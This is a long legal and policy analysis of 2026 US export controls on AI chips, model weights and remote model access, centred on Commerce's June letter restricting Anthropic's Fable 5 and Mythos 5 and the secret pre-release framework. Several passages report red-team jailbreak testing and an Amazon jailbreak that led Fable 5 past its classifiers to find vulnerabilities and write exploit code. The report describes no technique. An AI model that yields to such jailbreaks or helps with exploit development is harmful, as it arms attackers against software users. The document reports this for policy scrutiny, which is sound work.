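On 19 November 2026, BIS formalised the rescission it had announced 18 months earlier. The repeal was the last item in the summary of a rule on another subject, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips and ECCN 4E091. The special foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad depended on that entry, so that rule now has nothing to cover.

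Morrison Foerster noted that two parts of the 2025 rule survived. The first, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), lets companies send controlled chips and related technology to private firms that develop, make or store them, provided that the finished products are for customers outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries (BIS 2025). The second is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which had been BIS's first step in claiming jurisdiction over weights trained abroad. That step will still be in place if a later administration wants to control weights again.

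The main addition is the licence requirement for chips going to data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. BIS defined this as more than 12,000,000 TPP. At 16,000 TPP a chip, that is 750 chips. If they ran constantly at full speed, they would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations:

10^26 ÷ (750 × 10^15) ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 4.2 years

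The threshold is therefore far below what a company would need to train the kind of model that ECCN 4E091 covered, and it can apply to running models as well as training them. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between connected sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share workloads. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, whoever owns or operates it then needs the licence. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social-media user sees next, because it considered them a smaller threat.

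BIS also imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion, and restored the licensing that had applied to some other countries before 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* had listed controls on smuggling hotspots in Southeast Asia as one possible replacement for the rule. Patel had expressed concern about Malaysia and Brazil in January 2025. Companies with an American headquarters or parent do not need the new licence for these five countries if the exporter files reports. BIS thus kept the preference for American cloud companies after withdrawing the country tiers that had made it controversial. BIS also said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or further limit their access to chips.

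### Computing power as the thing to control

BIS disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. It also said in the announcement that the United States was committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. That had been policy since at least July 2025, when President Trump signed an order on exporting the "American AI technology stack", meaning everything a customer needs to use AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The order, which the White House lists on its *AI Action Plan* page, led to the American AI Exports Program. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued that the government should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, and that approving deals companies would have made anyway achieved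 little.

The United States could have promoted exports without repealing the weights control. The 2025 rule would have let an American cloud company put controlled weights in its own data centres in most of the world without a licence. The two policies would have conflicted when foreign customers outside the approved countries wanted to hold the weights themselves, and when governments resented having to ask for permission.

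The preference for controlling chips has a practical basis. Heim observed in January 2025 that of the three ingredients of AI (computing power, data and algorithms), only computing power involves a physical product that a government can stop at a border. The November rule extends that control to chips used remotely. But his argument for guarding weights still applies, because a Chinese company that cannot rent 750 chips in Malaysia without a licensed supplier could gain a great deal from a copy of a finished American model, and could run it on fewer chips or on chips in China.

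The United States now has no standing rule to address that danger. It formally had one in June 2026, when it wanted to keep two of Anthropic's models from foreign nationals, but it chose to send the company an order instead.

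## What happened when Washington restricted access to named models in June 2026?

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a voluntary scheme for the same kind of model (White House, 2026). The executive order deals mainly with cyber capabilities, the ability to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company let only a handful of organisations use it because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release.

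The executive order gave officials 60 days to produce a classified test of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and choose those partners with the government. The order contains no rule on foreign users, and under one clause the section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

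### Two models with the same weights

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

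Several safeguards kept Fable 5's customers from using those abilities. Anthropic had trained the model to decline dangerous requests and also ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block answers to requests that look like hacking. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some distance from anything dangerous.

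Getting past a model's safeguards is called jailbreaking. Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attempting it. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

### The letter of 12 June

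At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times published Bloomberg's account in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

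Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", but the legal term, "foreign person", is slightly narrower for people and wider for organisations. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful US resident, or any entity not incorporated in the United States. A French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office and a bank in London would both need a licence. An American working in Warsaw would also need one, because of the destination, but an American in Ohio would not.

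Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

The Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5, although Anthropic knew who each of them was. This directly harmed security, because the partners were using these models to repair software. InfoQ (2026) reported that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

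Lawyers dispute whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. BIS had never treated it as one before the order. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the agency had consistently treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order within two weeks.

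### Why the government acted

In his letter, Lutnick justified the restrictions by saying that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. He gave no facts to support this. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a problem.

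The problem was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells Anthropic's models. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The letter came after Amazon's findings reached the White House.

Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic believed Amazon had reached only the safety margin. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

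If these results are right, the jailbreak gave Chinese or Russian intelligence officers nothing they could not already have got from a Chinese model. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the tests covered only what Amazon had reported, not what a well-funded intelligence service might extract from Fable 5 with more time. Anthropic also says that the government's own testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

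Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says they thought some partners that already had Mythos were too closely linked to China, and reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. The worry about partners fits the letter better than the jailbreak does. The risk of a leak from a partner abroad would be a reason to take Mythos 5 away from partners, but a jailbreak of Fable 5 would not, because those partners already had Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards.

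On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for his reasons. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and whether anybody had first asked the company to fix the problem voluntarily.

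### Was Anthropic singled out?

Those questions mattered because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. The two sides had fallen out in February over a contract for AI on classified systems, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, set out the grounds for suspicion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Those grounds became stronger in late August, when a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported.

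None of these rulings concerned the export order, and some evidence suggests that the government's quarrel with Anthropic did not motivate it. The complaint came from Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic's. David Sacks, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote publicly that the administration wanted the flaw fixed and Fable 5 back on sale as soon as possible. Within two weeks the government was also holding back an OpenAI model, though it had no comparable quarrel with that company. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

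It remains hard to explain why the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch but sent Anthropic an order with criminal penalties after its own. Perhaps the only reason was that Fable 5 was already on the market. The government could have settled the matter by publishing a comparison of the two companies' models, but it has not.

### Annex A

Washington lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A" or to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Semafor reported that there were more than 100 of these entities, all American, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

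Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy, points out that neither the names on the list nor the criteria for choosing them are public. Anthropic restored the model only to the approved organisations, although an American company outside Annex A with no foreign employees had never needed a licence.

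The more dangerous model thus became available again first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. This makes sense if the government was concerned about who the users were, since it could check a hundred institutions in advance but not the general public. The list included no allied governments or companies. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, and Axios reported that the shutdown had set back allies' cyber capabilities.

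On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming work. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The government still had a say in who got Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on the day the controls ended that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

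According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to report malicious activity

In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also share what it learned about serious jailbreaks, give the government its threat reports before publication, and set aside staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research. It would also work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

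Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Giving the government early access to models had been optional under the executive order of 2 June, but Anthropic was now promising it, just after the government had shown it could shut down the company's best products in an evening.

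The Center for American Progress calls this a "stark contradiction" of the order's clause against licensing, but the clause only stops officials from treating that section of the order as a source of licensing power. Lutnick relied on export-control law instead, and another clause preserves the departments' existing powers. Still, a developer who took the order as a promise that it would never need permission learned otherwise within ten days.

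### OpenAI's limited release

The next model affected was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one responsible for science and technology policy, asked the company to release it only to a few approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

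OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model's three versions to around 20 companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI wrote that it had shared these partners' participation with the government, which leaves unclear whether the government approved the partners and who chose them. The company also wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, defenders and partners around the world. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved one.

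No law or letter required OpenAI to wait. As far as anyone has disclosed, the request did not depend on nationality, so an American company outside the 20 had to wait just as a German one did. For those 12 days, the government had limited a model to a short list of clients without using export controls. The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat. That is plausible, though OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate. It said the limited preview was the best route to a broad release within weeks.

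### The framework nobody outside may read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework required by the June order was complete. The official would not describe its contents and, according to Protect Democracy, said the government would not "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies in the industry. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive its details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling". Fortune (2026) quoted his objection that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

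The order of 2 June is still the public's source of information about access under the framework. A model is covered if its cyber capabilities pass a threshold, but the test and the threshold are classified. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria beyond those purposes and no procedure for organisations to apply.

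It is also unknown whether developers may share a covered model with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists this among the points left unsettled by the secrecy, which also prevents allied governments from looking up the answer. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.) The answer could affect foreign testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The order places the government's 30 days before release to "other trusted partners". If a foreign testing institute counts as one of those partners, it would have to wait its turn and could have little time left before the public launch. If the framework treats testing separately, existing arrangements could continue.

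Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, has tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, with some exemptions. It filed requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that these pages revealed the text only "very partly".

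Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that also grew out of the June order. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld in full all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

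The accompanying index lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The exemptions the government claimed for it include Exemption 1, which protects classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless only part of the document is classified. But the government also maintained that it could not separate out any part for release.

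### Compared with the 2025 rule

In January 2025 BIS had published its terms before it tried to enforce them. The measures of 2026 worked differently on nearly every point.

| | 2025 diffusion rule | Letters of June 2026 | Framework of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What was controlled** | Weights of closed-weight models above a compute threshold, but not remote use | Two named models, including remote use | Early access to models above a classified cyber threshold |
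| **Who was excluded** | Mainly recipients based outside the approved countries | At first, all foreign persons and destinations; from 26 June, those outside Annex A | Anyone not chosen as a trusted partner, until general release |
| **Were the terms public?** | Yes | No, though the press obtained the letters; Annex A is still secret | No |
| **How could an excluded party qualify?** | Apply for a licence, which BIS would presume to refuse | Apply for a licence, or get onto Annex A; no published criteria | Unknown |

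The 2025 rule and the letters applied to largely different people. A Polish software company could keep using an American model through an API under the 2025 rule, but lost its access in June 2026. A German carmaker that could have received a copy of the weights without a licence in 2025 could not even query Fable 5. BIS had also exempted the permanent foreign staff of American laboratories from the 2025 rule, whereas Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to their own company's models for two weeks. The letter of 12 June restricted access according to whether a person was foreign, so the same restriction applied to the British institute that had tested Fable 5 and to Russian military intelligence.

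The tests for coverage differ as well. A developer can calculate training compute before it begins training, so under the 2025 rule it could plan around the threshold. But Tech Policy Press points out that further training that uses little compute can change a model's abilities without bringing it over the threshold. A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly. When the test is secret, though, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and it may have spent a great deal of money by then. The letters set no general test, so OpenAI could not have worked out from them whether GPT-5.6 would be restricted next.

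Critics could attack the 2025 rule more easily because it was published, and they did. They could count the countries left out, and companies could estimate lost sales. Nobody can do this with Annex A. A hospital group left off the list cannot know whether officials refused it or never considered it, and companies may not know that a competitor has better tools. In 2026, private bargains over models replaced the openness that Janet Egan had noted in the 2025 rule.

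Neither system gave outsiders much chance of getting access. Under the 2025 rule, the Polish company could have read exactly why BIS would probably refuse it the weights, but its only remedy would have been to come under an owner from an approved country. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, defended the letters as quick, and a hundred institutions did have Mythos 5 cleared within two weeks, while the 2025 rule sat unenforced in the regulations for 18 months. BIS could have combined some of the letters' speed with some of the rule's clarity. Mayer Brown suggested that once the agency had identified the technical features that worried it, it could publish them in a holding category of the control list, so that all developers would know which models were likely to need a licence.

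## Does US export control law reach model weights and remote access to models?

A licence requirement under ECRA applies only to the export, reexport or in-country transfer of an item the Act covers. The Act probably covers model weights, and sending them abroad is an export under any interpretation. Remote use of a model is harder to bring under the Act because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce nevertheless applied the Act to remote use in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

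### Weights as technology

ECRA (chapter 58 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, 2021) defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines a commodity as any article, material or supply other than software or technology. Model weights are a file of numbers, so they must be software or technology.

The EAR define software as programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. Weights are numbers that a program works on, not instructions. They fit better under technology, which ECRA defines to include information in any form that is "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Without the right weights, a model's program produces gibberish, so the weights are necessary for using the model.

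The EAR definition, reproduced in *Technology Definitions* by the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, also starts from "necessary" information. It lists "operation" separately from "use". This helps the government because weights serve mainly to operate a model, whereas BIS's definition of "use" also covers installation, maintenance and repair.

The EAR contain both "necessary" and "required", although Mayer Brown says they use "required" where ECRA has "necessary". "Required" is narrower and applies later, when an exporter works out which technology an entry on the control list covers. It means only the part of the technology that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. For example, a manual for starting up the servers may be necessary for running a model, but it is not peculiarly responsible for the model's skill at finding software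 flaws.

Both tests assume that the technology serves some other item, which the government would have to name. BIS avoided this problem in 2025 by listing model parameters in ECCN 4E091, in the technology group. The choice of group also mattered for foreign staff in the United States, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If BIS had classified weights as software, developers could have argued that they resemble object code because only a machine can read them.

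Lawyers who doubt the June letter mostly accept this treatment of weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls. The Harvard Law Review essay says that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick went further than the 2025 rule by naming Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 themselves as the controlled items. Mayer Brown observes that, if that is what he meant, Commerce was for the first time treating an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The model that customers use also includes the program that runs the weights and the safeguards around them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights and differ in their safeguards, so a control on the weights would have covered both equally. But on 26 June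 Commerce released Mythos 5 to selected institutions and kept Fable 5 under restriction. This is easier to understand as a control on two services than as a control on weights.

A service is not obviously "information", and Lutnick did not identify any item that the two models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The government could cite the EAR's note on technology, which lists "models" alongside blueprints, diagrams and formulae. But Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a language model.

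Rozenshtein also suggests that when a model writes code for breaking into a computer network, its answer may be information necessary for developing or using an item the EAR already cover, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The developer would then export technology each time it sent such an answer abroad. An advantage of this theory is that something does cross the border. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and most of the answers Fable 5's customers received were not dangerous. Rozenshtein therefore thinks a ban on all foreign access would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters did not work. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter mentioned neither individual outputs nor the controlled items they might help to build.

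### Is using a model remotely an export?

Under ECRA, a developer exports an item by sending it out of the United States or by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country.

When a customer in Warsaw sends a request to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia. If the item is the weights, nobody has sent it out of the United States. For a French engineer using the same service in San Francisco, the question is whether the developer has "released" technology to the engineer. According to the Harvard essay, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. The engineer sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

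The government's best reply is that a foreign company can obtain part of what a model can do by training on its answers, a practice called distillation, without ever seeing the weights. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay counters by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source code, yet BIS does not treat giving a foreign person object code in the United States as a deemed export. BIS also knew about distillation when it wrote the 2025 rule, but it addressed the problem through the way it counted training compute and did not restrict API access.

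Another difficulty for the government is that, if answering a customer's questions releases the technology, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people before the letter arrived. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have invoked the exclusion for published technology and software. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the exclusion requires that people be free to pass the technology on, and Fable 5 subscribers have no weights to pass on. But their not having the weights also makes it hard to argue that they received the technology at all.

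BIS's past advice supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions (published answers to exporters' questions) from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies across the industry relied on these opinions and that all three were still on BIS's website after the June letter. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the same position as current in January 2026. Advisory opinions are not regulations, and BIS can change its position, but it had not told the industry that it had done so.

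The November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies its licence requirement to chips, which exporters physically ship, so it does not settle the question for models.

Other laws offer little help. The Treasury Department already bans some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute, so federal power does reach some remote services. But the Harvard essay notes that Congress barred the use of IEEPA against "informational materials", a limit that ECRA lacks, and that Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Commerce also cannot simply apply Treasury's reading of IEEPA to ECRA, because IEEPA covers "transactions" and ECRA covers exports.

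### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed a bill on this gap, the *Remote Access Security Act*, by 369 votes to 22 five months before the letter. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA as a separate activity alongside export, reexport and in-country transfer. It defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Commerce secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

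The bill's sponsors had chips in mind. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, describes a "dangerous loophole" that lets adversaries use American AI chips through the cloud when they cannot buy them. The bill's wording is broad enough to cover models too. If weights are an item, a customer in Warsaw who queries them over the internet has remote access to an item. So does the French engineer in San Francisco if the server is in Virginia, because the definition depends on the user's status and distance from the machine and does not require a border between them.

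Commerce can already tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence, and the bill would also extend this power to remote access. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned "regulations" on remote access, but not of letters. The bill would therefore legalise the method that Commerce used in June and let it stay mostly secret.

The bill has not become law, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists it as before the Senate's banking committee. Senators introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. According to the summary in LegiPlex's *Remote Access Security Act*, the Senate version concerns "foreign persons of concern" and includes provisions for items on the Commerce Control List. A bank in London would presumably not be a person of concern. BIS deleted the entry for weights from the list in November, so if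 the final law applied only to listed items, BIS would have to put weights back on the list before it could restrict remote access to them.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the House vote as a sign that existing law does not reach remote access. The inference is reasonable but not strong. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and courts give little weight to what one chamber thought in 2026 about an Act that Congress passed in 2018. The definition of "export" is better evidence for the same conclusion.

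### The two grounds in the June letter

Lutnick cited ECRA section 4817(b)(1), on emerging and foundational technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, on military-intelligence users. Just Security had expected Commerce to use its power over weapons of mass destruction instead.

Section 4817 does allow letters. Congress told the secretary to control certain technology, and allowed temporary controls that take effect by "informing a person that a license is required for export" (text from FindLaw). But this power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, the President runs a process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify technologies that are essential to national security, and the process must include a public comment period (U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational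 technologies*). When the section was new, the law firm Akin Gump also read it as requiring a regular interagency process (*The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, 2018).

BIS has since stopped classifying technologies as "emerging" or "foundational" because doing so had delayed controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*. BIS still has to identify each technology.

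The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, on what authority it had bypassed that process. They also asked for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding, the names of those who carried out the technical tests, and the criteria for lifting the restriction. The Office of Rep. Liccardo gave Commerce until 26 June to reply.

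Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters.

That may be a sufficient answer for section 744.22(b), but it does not meet the objection under section 4817. There, the other departments' role comes before any letter, when the government decides which technologies the section covers. Kessler's testimony suggests that Commerce skipped a condition of the power it was using, unless officials had already identified models like Fable 5 in an earlier process. Commerce has not publicly pointed to any such identification.

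Kessler also denied that the letter was "based on a phone call", after Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the government had assessed the risks itself, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the part of Commerce that does such work. According to Anthropic, the centre found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government had authority to make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order.

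The second ground, section 744.22(b), is firmer in one respect because it also applies to items that are not on the control list. BIS can use it to require a licence for specific exports if it finds an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk.

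It is less clear that this risk can support a worldwide licence requirement. The government can argue that diversion usually runs through third countries. A Russian agency that wants an American product will buy it through a company in Dubai or Istanbul, so a control covering only exports to Russia would achieve little. This is a serious argument for controlling weights, since any foreign copy could end up in Russia. It is weaker for remote use, because the developer can close a suspicious account, leaving the agency without the model.

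If a general fear of diversion is enough to justify a licence requirement for every country and every user, the regulation's list of countries no longer limits anything. BIS's power also concerns "specific" exports, but Lutnick's letter covered all of them. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. In a post that Gizmodo quoted in *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". The letter required a licence for exports, reexports and transfers, and if answering a customer is none of these, Anthropic could lawfully have continued to do so.

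Commerce had a narrower option. ECRA also requires the President to control Americans' activities related to specific "foreign military intelligence services", even if nobody exports an item. Under that power, the government could forbid an American developer to serve Russian military intelligence through an API. The power would not cover service to an ordinary customer in Canada, and Lutnick did not cite it.

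### What a court could review

A company that thinks a federal agency has broken the law usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts strike down arbitrary or unlawful decisions. The APA also requires agencies to publish most proposed rules for comment. Section 4821 of ECRA exempts export controls from both provisions, so BIS can issue a rule without asking for comments, and a court cannot use the APA to set aside a control that BIS explained badly.

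The exemption from the APA does not remove the comment period for emerging technologies, because Congress wrote that period into ECRA itself. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, including claims that a control on AI violates free speech. They can also argue that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning wholly outside the powers that Congress gave them. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed a claim of this kind under an earlier export statute that also restricted review.

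Such a claim is hard to win. The Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), and normally expects the challenger to show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in the statute. ECRA's policy section requires the control system to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The secret letter, with its 90-minute deadline, did not meet that standard, but the language is probably too general to count as a specific prohibition. The identification requirement in section 4817 is more specific, but a court might still uphold the letter on the military-intelligence ground alone.

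A company could instead defy the letter and raise the same arguments in its defence if the government sought penalties. The court would then have to decide whether an export had occurred. This would put the company in a better legal position, but it would risk criminal conviction if it lost.

In either kind of case, judges would have to interpret the word "export". Until 2024, they generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and courts now decide for themselves which reading is best. The ruling helps a challenger less here than elsewhere, because it rests on the APA's review provisions, which do not apply to actions under ECRA. The government might also ask for deference to BIS's reading of its own regulations, which use the terms "release" and "deemed export". Courts still allow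 this when a regulation is truly ambiguous, but usually not when the new reading surprises the industry, and here BIS would have to reconcile its new reading with three advisory opinions.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that, under this doctrine and other principles of administrative law, an agency would need a new law from Congress before it could license the release of AI models. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026), published before the letter, predicts that courts will block any licensing system that lacks a plausible basis in statute.

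Neither work was about export controls, where the government does have a statute. A rule on sending weights abroad resembles what Congress plainly authorised in 2018, even if the technology is new. A rule on who may use a general-purpose service with hundreds of millions of customers looks much more like a major question. Judges disagree about how far the major questions doctrine applies to national security, so relying on it would be risky for either side.

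One case could have tested some of this. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to restore its access while the case went on, to prevent the destruction of its business. Section 4821 is a direct obstacle to the APA claim, so the argument from ECRA's text matters most.

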